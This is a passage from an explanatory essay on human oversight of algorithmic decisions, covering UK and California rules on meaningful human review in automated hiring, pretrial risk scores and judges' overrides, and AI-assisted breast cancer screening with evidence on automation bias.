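The ICO does not count choosing the weights behind the scores as meaningful human involvement, even when a recruiter has decided, for instance, that adaptability matters more than experience in a given job. This design work happens long before any decision about a particular person and cannot change that person's result. The ICO's position fits the distinction between control set in advance and real-time control. Someone who chooses good weights may do more for applicants overall than someone who reads applications, but cannot notice that the tool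 has scored one applicant's career break wrongly.

### Article 22A and the choice it leaves employers

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended its own version. Under the new Article 22A, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Fit scores are a form of profiling, so an employer whose managers see little else will find it harder to show that their involvement is meaningful.

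The ICO's own test is whether the person involved has real influence over the outcome before it takes effect, with the power, freedom and skill to change it, or applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate. In the regulator's example of a review that passes, a tool ranks candidates on their interview answers, and a recruiter then goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, looks at other material such as CVs, and decides on each candidate. The tool may be just as influential here as in the red, amber and green example, but the recruiter considers every candidate and has some information that did not come from the tool.

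The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), gives more detail. The regulator put it out for consultation on 31 March, and it was still a draft in June 2026. The ICO plans to use it as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

In the EU, an employer that wants to reject people automatically needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. In the UK, it can now generally do so on an ordinary legal basis, such as its legitimate interests, if it applies the safeguards in Article 22C. (Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.) The safeguards require the employer to tell applicants about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. An employer that doesn't want to apply them must ensure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate,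 including the red ones.

The safeguards will often take less staff time. In the invented hiring round, reading the 750 neglected applications would take another 62.5 hours. If 30 of those applicants contest their rejections and each case takes 20 minutes, the employer needs only 10 hours. Almost all of that time is saved because the other applicants do not contest, and some of them will have been wrongly rejected. Someone who has applied for forty jobs is unlikely to challenge each refusal, particularly if the explanation is vague.

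Even so, openly automating the decision, with safeguards, seems better for applicants than a nominal human review. In the ICO's example, candidates rated red don't get a proper reading or a right to one, because the employer believes its manager has already read their applications properly. If the employer admitted the tool was rejecting them, they could at least ask for a person to review their applications.

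The ICO's findings also suggest that part of the problem is how employers understand their tools. The regulator had earlier found that many suppliers neither designed nor marketed their tools for making decisions alone, and it now expects suppliers to review their design and marketing. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a vendor, but these respondents did not claim that a manager made the decision.

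### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator has written its test as a list. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For the involvement to count, the human reviewer must:

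- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

All three conditions must hold. The manager who glances at red candidates has the authority and may well understand the scores, but fails the second condition. A junior recruiter who reads every file but needs a director's permission to advance a red candidate arguably fails the third.

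The UK and California tests would probably lead to the same result in most cases. California's is easier to turn into a checklist, which helps businesses that want to comply but also those that want to look compliant. Uber's protocols, for example, required reviewers to consider facts beyond the software's signal, which is close to California's second condition. Uber's problem in Amsterdam was that it couldn't show what the reviewers had done. The UK wording is vaguer, but a regulator can more easily use it against a process that satisfies every item on paper.

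Both tests are narrower than Colorado's 2024 "substantial factor" test. An earlier California draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human's decision, but the regulator dropped that provision before adopting the rules. A recruiter who properly reads every file can therefore rely heavily on the tool's ranking without the California rules applying. If the rules apply, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it used the technology, and in many cases let them opt out.

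### Evidence that a review is real

Participants at an ICO roundtable said a key challenge is showing that human involvement is more than token. Employers and platforms already hold much of the relevant evidence in their software logs, but each kind of evidence has limits.

Time per case is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is better at exposing a bad review than confirming a good one. Nobody can read a page of interview answers in five seconds, but a manager who keeps a file open for five minutes may not be reading it. Averages are misleading too. In the invented hiring round, the manager averaged 78 seconds per applicant, though no applicant got close to that. The employer should therefore report times separately for red, amber and green candidates.

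Logs can also record what the reviewer saw. A manager who never opened the answers had only the colour to go on, while one who read them and the CV could at least have noticed that the tool had misread something. It also matters whether the reviewer had information the tool lacked, as Uber's staff did after interviewing the fourth driver.

It is harder to tell from a log whether reviewers have the authority to change an outcome. A written policy that lets managers depart from the score is weak evidence if they must justify every departure in writing but never have to justify following the score. Past cases are stronger evidence. An employer that can name several red-rated candidates whom managers invited to interview has shown that its managers can change the outcome. Uber gave the Court of Appeal no examples of this kind.

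A low override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the recommendation, can't by itself show that a manager is approving recommendations without scrutiny or that the tool is accurate. If two managers each receive 1,000 recommended rejections and each overturn 20, both have an override rate of 2%. But if the first manager's tool was wrong about only those 20 candidates, that manager caught every error. If the second manager's tool was wrong about 200, including the 20 overturned, that manager missed 180 errors, or 90% of them.

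A higher rate isn't necessarily reassuring. Suppose the manager in the earlier example rejects 90 of the 150 green candidates after reading their applications and overturns none of the 600 red ratings. The manager has departed from the tool's recommendation for 12% of the 750 candidates, which looks like independent judgement, but every departure was a rejection and no red candidate benefited.

A reviewer could pass all of these checks and still mostly follow the tool. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI that the researchers had made racially biased. The participants were recruited online and were not necessarily professional recruiters. They saw the candidates' résumés and made the final choice themselves. Without an AI, or with an unbiased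 one, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a biased AI, they favoured the group it was biased towards up to 90% of the time.

A log from this experiment could have recorded people opening résumés and making choices they had full authority to make. The researchers could detect the bias only by comparing those choices with the ones people made without the AI's advice.

An employer can make a similar comparison by giving a random sample of rejected applications to a second reviewer who doesn't see the scores. In 200 of the first manager's rejections, that reviewer would ideally find no strong candidates, compared with about 37 in 200 of the second manager's. Reviewers disagree even without an AI, so the employer would also need to know how often two people reach different conclusions about the same application. The sample would help only the people in it and future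 applicants. Under the ICO's test, the employer would still have to give everyone else either a proper review or the safeguards.

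## How judges use pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person will wait for trial at home or in jail, and on what terms. Many judges see a risk score before deciding. A 2019 survey found that close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a pretrial tool, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023). Researchers in Wisconsin and Utah have measured how much a score sways decisions about real defendants by showing it to judges in only some cases.

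Pretrial risk tools are advisory systems, but a delay is more serious here than in lending because defendants are usually in jail while they wait for a judge to read their files.

### From a prediction to a recommendation

The best-studied tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop. It predicts whether a person released before trial will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The first two predictions are scores from 1 to 6, and the third is a yes-or-no flag. The PSA uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not their race or sex. Its formula is simple by current standards. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, notes that most risk tools in use rely on classical statistics, not machine learning.

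A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation. Each jurisdiction sets its own framework based on its resources and tolerance for risk, so the same scores can lead to release in one county and cash bail in another. The judge may accept, change or ignore the recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a *signature bond*, where the defendant promises to return to court and pays nothing, and *cash bail*, where the defendant must deposit money to be released. The judge can also impose conditions such as drug testing.

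Pretrial risk scores predict better than chance but are far from certain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. An AUC of 0.7 means that, given one person who went on to offend and one who did not, the tool gives the offender the higher score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A high score also doesn't mean that a new crime is likely. Of the people Kentucky released in 2018 despite a higher predicted risk of reoffending, 76% faced no new charge before trial, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*.

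### Kentucky after 2011

Kentucky has used pretrial scores since 1976 (McKay, *Who decides?*, 2025). A 2011 law required judges to consider the scores, and from June of that year judges also received a recommendation to set lenient bail for defendants who scored below a cutoff.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) compared decisions before and after the law in more than a million criminal cases. Judges considerably changed the bail they set, but few additional people went free. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimated that the release rate rose four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, and would have risen 37 points if judges had followed the tool. Criminal Legal News reported in *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* that more than half of the gain had disappeared by 2016, that later legal changes gave judges more room to ignore recommendations,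 and that nobody monitored whether they did. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the law's effects from those of other changes in those years, but it shows that judges didn't simply defer to the tool.

The recommendations did influence Kentucky's judges. Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) isolates the effect of adding a recommendation, since the judges had already seen the scores before June 2011. In cases near the cutoff, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%, though it gave the judge no new information about the defendant's risk. Albright suggests that recommendations reduce the consequences of mistakes for judges. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that release was the official recommendation. This result is compatible with the small effect Stevenson found, because it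 concerns marginal cases and the terms of bail, and some defendants would have paid cash bail and gone home anyway.

Judges also applied the recommendations unevenly. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that they were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with the same moderate risk rating. Stevenson, quoted in Criminal Legal News, explains that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Other facts in the files could in principle explain some of the gap, so the finding alone doesn't prove prejudice. But even if a tool doesn't use race, race can still affect the decision when judges are free to interpret the same label differently for Black and white defendants.

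Kentucky's later Administrative Release programme let eligible people arrested for minor offences go without waiting for a judge. Albright (2025) found that the share released on a promise to return, with no money bail, more than tripled, rising by 50 percentage points. That figure measures the terms of release, not how many people left jail, and the programme covered easier cases than the 2011 law. Even so, the contrast with that law suggests that a state that wants more lenient bail will achieve much more by changing the default than by advising judges.

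### The Dane County trial

Kosuke Imai and a team that included the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges, in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and the judge received a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout listed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

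The first analysis covered 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest in the study. Overall, the PSA seemed to make no difference. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the PSA and 948 with it. The PSA may have made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for high-risk men, but it had no clear effect on racial differences.

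The equal totals hide some influence, as becomes clear once the cases are split by what the PSA recommended. The table uses counts from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
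| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

Seeing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommendation made the judge more lenient when it was lenient and harsher when it was harsh, and the two effects cancelled out. The judge agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases without seeing it and about 76% after seeing it, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

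### The outcomes nobody sees

To find out whether the recommendation improved decisions, researchers have to know which decisions were wrong. They can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because nobody sees what that person would have done if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, since the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

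Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released defendants with the same score if they had been released too. The judge may have jailed them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat described in the police report, that made them more dangerous.

Some studies get around this by comparing judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random. A strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, of whom 10 offend, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 14 offend. The lenient judge releases ten more defendants, and four more offend. Assuming the lenient judge would also release everyone the strict judge releases, about 40% of the defendants whom only the strict judge would jail are likely to offend if released. The method provides no direct evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

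The Dane County trial allows a comparison with fewer assumptions. The two groups were alike, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, though unknown, should be the same in both. If the PSA leads the judge to give more of these people signature bonds, fewer of them receive unnecessary cash bail.

In the first-year data, 22.4% of defendants in the group without the PSA received a signature bond and then committed a new offence, compared with 21.3% in the group with it. The share who received a signature bond and did not reoffend was 52.4% without the PSA and 53.1% with it. By this reasoning, the judge's error rate was less than two percentage points lower with the PSA, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Using slightly updated data in the journal version of their paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) also found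 no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy.

They also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. The trial didn't test this, so they could only calculate a range of possible results, but the PSA alone would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Which of the two is preferable depends on how bad unnecessary cash bail is considered to be. For missed court dates, the judge does better if one unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as one signature bond for a person who then fails to appear. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the PSA's inputs. Newer models might do better, but they would still lack whatever the judge learned at the hearing.

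*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, the share receiving signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But new crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it.

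They offer two likely explanations, that the PSA didn't separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County and that bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so even perfect recommendations could have changed the outcome only for that group. Bail's weak deterrent effect would explain why crime did not fall, but not why the judge's accuracy failed to improve, because the accuracy measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, whether or not bail would stop them. A weak tool, or a judge who follows it in the wrong cases, better explains the lack of improvement in accuracy.

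A second trial, in four Utah counties, produced a different pattern from Dane County's. Utah's judges make the first decision from a file, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases and finds that the judges were much harsher than the PSA. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges who did not see the recommendation imposed cash bail on about 80% of defendants. Seeing the recommendation lowered that share to about 72%, so judges still rejected it most of the time.

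### When overrides help

Supporters of letting judges override a score usually argue that judges have information the tool lacks. Opponents argue that judges also respond to irrelevant things, such as a defendant's manner or their own tiredness, and that overrides bring back the inconsistency and bias the tool was meant to reduce. Under the error model, overrides help only if judges correct more mistakes than they introduce.

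*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges improve on a risk algorithm when they override it, using bail decisions from October 2016 onwards in one US city where cases were randomly assigned to judges. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, only about six of the 62 judges in the sample, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

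Although few judges were successful, evidence from case files suggests that their results were not just luck. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the researchers collected facts from these files that the algorithm had not used, and that these facts helped predict the decisions of the successful judges but not those of the others. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups had private information, but the successful judges were better at telling which of it mattered.

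Other research supports the view that much of what judges add is noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained one model to predict defendants' behaviour and another to predict judges' decisions. In simulations, using the first model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. The second model also did better than the judges, even though it only imitated them. Imitation smooths out judges' inconsistencies from case to case, so those inconsistencies probably made their decisions worse. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, often releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

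These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA, partly because the tools differ. A tool can also rank defendants well but recommend cash bail too often because officials set the cutoff too low. A judge who overrides many of those recommendations may be correcting the county's policy rather than the tool's predictions. Conversely, judges in Utah may want more caution than the framework recommends. Their overrides are unlikely to rest on much private information, since they had no hearing and the officer's statement was only a paragraph or two long.

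Outside pressure can also change how judges use their discretion. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. This fits Albright's suggestion that recommendations help judges partly by protecting them from blame.

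The evidence favours keeping overrides but not trusting them by default. Removing them would lose the contribution of the few judges who use them well, and would leave nobody to correct a tool as harsh as Dane County's. But a court that never examines its overrides cannot tell whether its judges use them well. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, advise the county to clarify its override procedures and monitor their effects. Monitoring has to allow for selective labels, or a judge who jails nearly everyone will seem to make very few mistakes.

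### *State v. Loomis* and the judge's reasons

The leading US case on how judges may use risk scores concerns sentencing, which takes place after conviction. In 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to a charge involving the car. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned his high risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the tool's maker kept its method secret and the tool took his sex into account (ABA Journal, *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*).

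In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge should also explain that the score is only one of many factors, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had relied on other, independent factors and had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

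The judge is therefore responsible for the sentence, and a defendant who suspects that the score decided it can appeal, but this is hard to prove. Like the "determining role" in the SCHUFA ruling, the Loomis rule depends on how much the score influenced the decision. The main evidence is the judge's own account, which in this case came after Loomis had challenged the sentence. Even an honest judge may not know what the sentence would have been without the score. The reasons on record don't settle the question either, because a long criminal record is a good independent reason for a severe sentence and also tends to raise the score.

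In Dane County, when the PSA recommended cash bail, showing the judge the recommendation raised the share of defendants who received cash bail by about eight percentage points. Roughly eight in every 100 of these defendants therefore received it because of the recommendation, but nobody can tell which ones. Written reasons can reveal little about this influence, because the judge could probably have given ordinary reasons in every case.

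The rule is also unclear about close cases. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin points out that, all else being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely. If a judge is undecided between probation and prison and chooses prison because of a high score, the score was only one factor among many, but the defendant would have received probation without it.

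A court could get better evidence of a score's influence by having judges record a provisional sentence before they see the score. If the final sentence is the same, the score did not determine it. If a judge moves from probation to prison after seeing the score and learns nothing else in between, the defendant has something specific to appeal. Judges might resist the extra work, and some would probably keep their provisional sentence to avoid questions, which would limit the score's influence. Withholding scores from a random half of cases, as Dane County did, would be harder for judges to manipulate and would show how much scores change sentences across a court. But it would not show whether the score changed a particular defendant's sentence, so a defendant in Loomis's position would still have to rely on the judge's account.

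## AI advice in breast cancer screening

Screening programmes regularly X-ray the breasts of healthy women to find cancers before they cause symptoms. Radiologists read the images, called mammograms, and decide which women to recall for further tests. A programme can learn far more about its mistakes than a bail court can, because the tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and doctors often diagnose a missed cancer within a couple of years. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI advice with about 106,000 women, could therefore count both unnecessary recalls and missed cancers.

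### How MASAI replaced most second readings

European programmes normally use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read each woman's images. In Germany the two work independently, and a consensus conference may settle difficult cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The second reader can catch a cancer the first missed, but double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, which is scarce. Radiologists in these programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer.

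MASAI used an AI system called Transpara to decide which examinations needed a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.

| AI score | Share of examinations | Radiologists reading | AI marks on suspicious areas |
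|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | About 70% | One | No |
| 8–9 | About 20% | One | Yes |
| 10 | About 10% | Two | Yes |

Radiologists could see the score from the start. The marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on only at the end of their reading. This partly resembles having judges record a provisional sentence before they see a risk score. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, radiologists were instructed to recall the woman unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.

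The AI is advisory on recall, because a radiologist has to decide whether to recall or clear each woman. The AI's score also determines by default whether one or two radiologists read an examination, and about 90% of examinations lose their second reader without anyone having to approve it. By Baum and Laux's test, this allocation of readers is supervised, since a radiologist who finds a case difficult can refer it to a meeting where two radiologists reassess it. But a radiologist who overlooks a tumour has no reason to request a meeting, so this safeguard is weakest in the cases where a second reader would have been most useful.

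The software failed to analyse the images of 342 women in the AI group, so two readers examined those images, as in ordinary double reading.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. The same 16 radiologists read images from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

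| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives. The detection rate rose 29%, from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, while the number of readings fell by 44%. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

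The trial is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the additional detections came from the marks, from the instruction about the riskiest 1%, or from radiologists looking harder at images with high scores. A hospital that used the same software but showed the marks immediately, or dropped the second reader for high scores too, could not assume it would get the same results. The trial also used only one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening.

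### Cancers found between screenings

The AI might have helped radiologists find some cancers while making them miss others, so the trial's main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

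The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than with double reading, and it met that standard. The best estimate is that the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, at 82 against 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

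Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with AI. Screening caught 338 of 420 known cancers (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but 65 more were diagnosed in the AI group, with 76 more found at screening and 11 fewer found afterwards. Some of this difference may be due to chance. The rest is probably because the control group had similar cancers that were not diagnosed before the next screening. Many would presumably have been found later, when they might have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused any harm, and in those cases the AI led to unnecessary treatment.

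Once a woman has been treated, nobody can observe what her cancer would have done if left alone. Screening therefore also has a selective labels problem, although it affects fewer outcomes than in bail decisions. Reassuringly, the AI did not increase detection of low-grade *in situ* cancers, which have not invaded surrounding tissue and are often harmless. But José Daniel Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

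Many Swedish regions have nonetheless started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. Given the shortage of radiologists, this seems reasonable even if the AI turns out to only match double reading.

### What radiologists do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice, whereas the AI in MASAI was usually right. The study asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a category suggested by what they believed was a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

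| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, resisted wrong advice best, but they still chose the correct category less than half the time when the advice was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm of wrong advice because the experiment had no comparison without advice. Right advice may have raised the scores in the first column.

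The figures also don't show how often radiologists would err in a clinic. Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The AI's error rate alone makes a large difference. Over the 40 mammograms, inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time. If only one suggestion in 50 had been wrong and they had reacted in the same way, they would have been right about 78% of the time.

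Radiologists might react differently in real screening than in the experiment. They may take more care with a real patient, but they may also check less if the AI is almost never wrong. A wrong BI-RADS category doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, since the two lowest categories for a completed examination both send the woman back to routine screening. The experiment shows that even experts are susceptible to automation bias, but it doesn't measure how many cancers that bias would cause a screening programme to miss.

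Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after feedback from an AI that was right and fell by 4.8 points after feedback from one that was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would raise overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong in nearly three-quarters of cases. Participants gave an answer before they saw the feedback, which may have made them less willing to follow bad advice. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, more than it did for the group as a whole.

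Experience also mattered in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where an AI marked harmless features of brain scans as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without it. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so this is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune to automation bias.

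### Cancers the AI misses

An AI tool's failure to mark a cancer can be more dangerous than a false mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes an experiment by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, in which ten readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less thoroughly with the AI.

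False alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cases where the AI wrongly marked something as suspicious, readers' specificity was 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The difference may be because a mark gives the reader a particular spot to inspect and dismiss, while a missed cancer leaves the reader to search the whole image. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test, so these percentages don't transfer directly to a clinic either.

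In MASAI, this risk was greatest for the roughly 70% of examinations with low scores. If the AI missed a cancer there, the only radiologist reading the images saw no marks and a reassuring score. Such misses probably harmed some women, but the interval cancer rate suggests they were not common enough to outweigh the benefits of the arrangement. A programme could reduce the risk further by hiding the score as well as the marks until the radiologist finishes a first reading.

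Training may not be enough to keep physicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI but still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. A second radiologist who sees the first one's opinion may therefore be biased in much the same way.

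### When a human with AI beats both alone

MASAI compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it *augmentation* when a human with AI does better than a human alone, and *synergy* when the combination also does better than the AI alone.

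An analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 found that, on average, humans and AI together performed better than humans alone (augmentation), but not better than both humans alone and AI alone (synergy). In standard deviations, which allow comparisons between different tasks, the combination scored 0.64 higher than humans alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the two. It scored 0.46 higher than humans alone when humans were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

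One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns, using an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. With pictures of birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the error model, this would mean that they correct more of the AI's mistakes and change fewer of its right answers to wrong ones.

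AI has improved greatly since these experiments, so a human now lowers performance on more tasks, and the average for today's systems could well be worse. But the results varied widely, and many of the experiments used students or online workers, who are less likely than an experienced radiologist to know when to disagree with the AI.

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a radiology society's press release about the Dratsch experiment, suggests showing doctors how confident the AI is and teaching them how it reasons. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference on average. They think it is more promising to divide the work in advance and give the AI only the parts it does better. Only three of their 106 experiments tried this, and the average gain could have been due to chance. In MASAI, a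 much larger test of a similar idea, the AI sorts the examinations and the radiologists decide whom to recall.

The newer evidence is mixed. Sánchez's review covers trials in which AI helped doctors find cancers and *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It also covers a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that doctors can check a marked spot on an image quickly, but that checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Sánchez selected the studies alone and without a systematic procedure.

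A more encouraging result comes from combining human and AI opinions instead of giving one person the AI's advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that included both humans and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because humans and AI tended to make different mistakes. The benefit depends on the opinions being at least partly independent, and a doctor's opinion is less independent if the doctor sees the AI's answer first.

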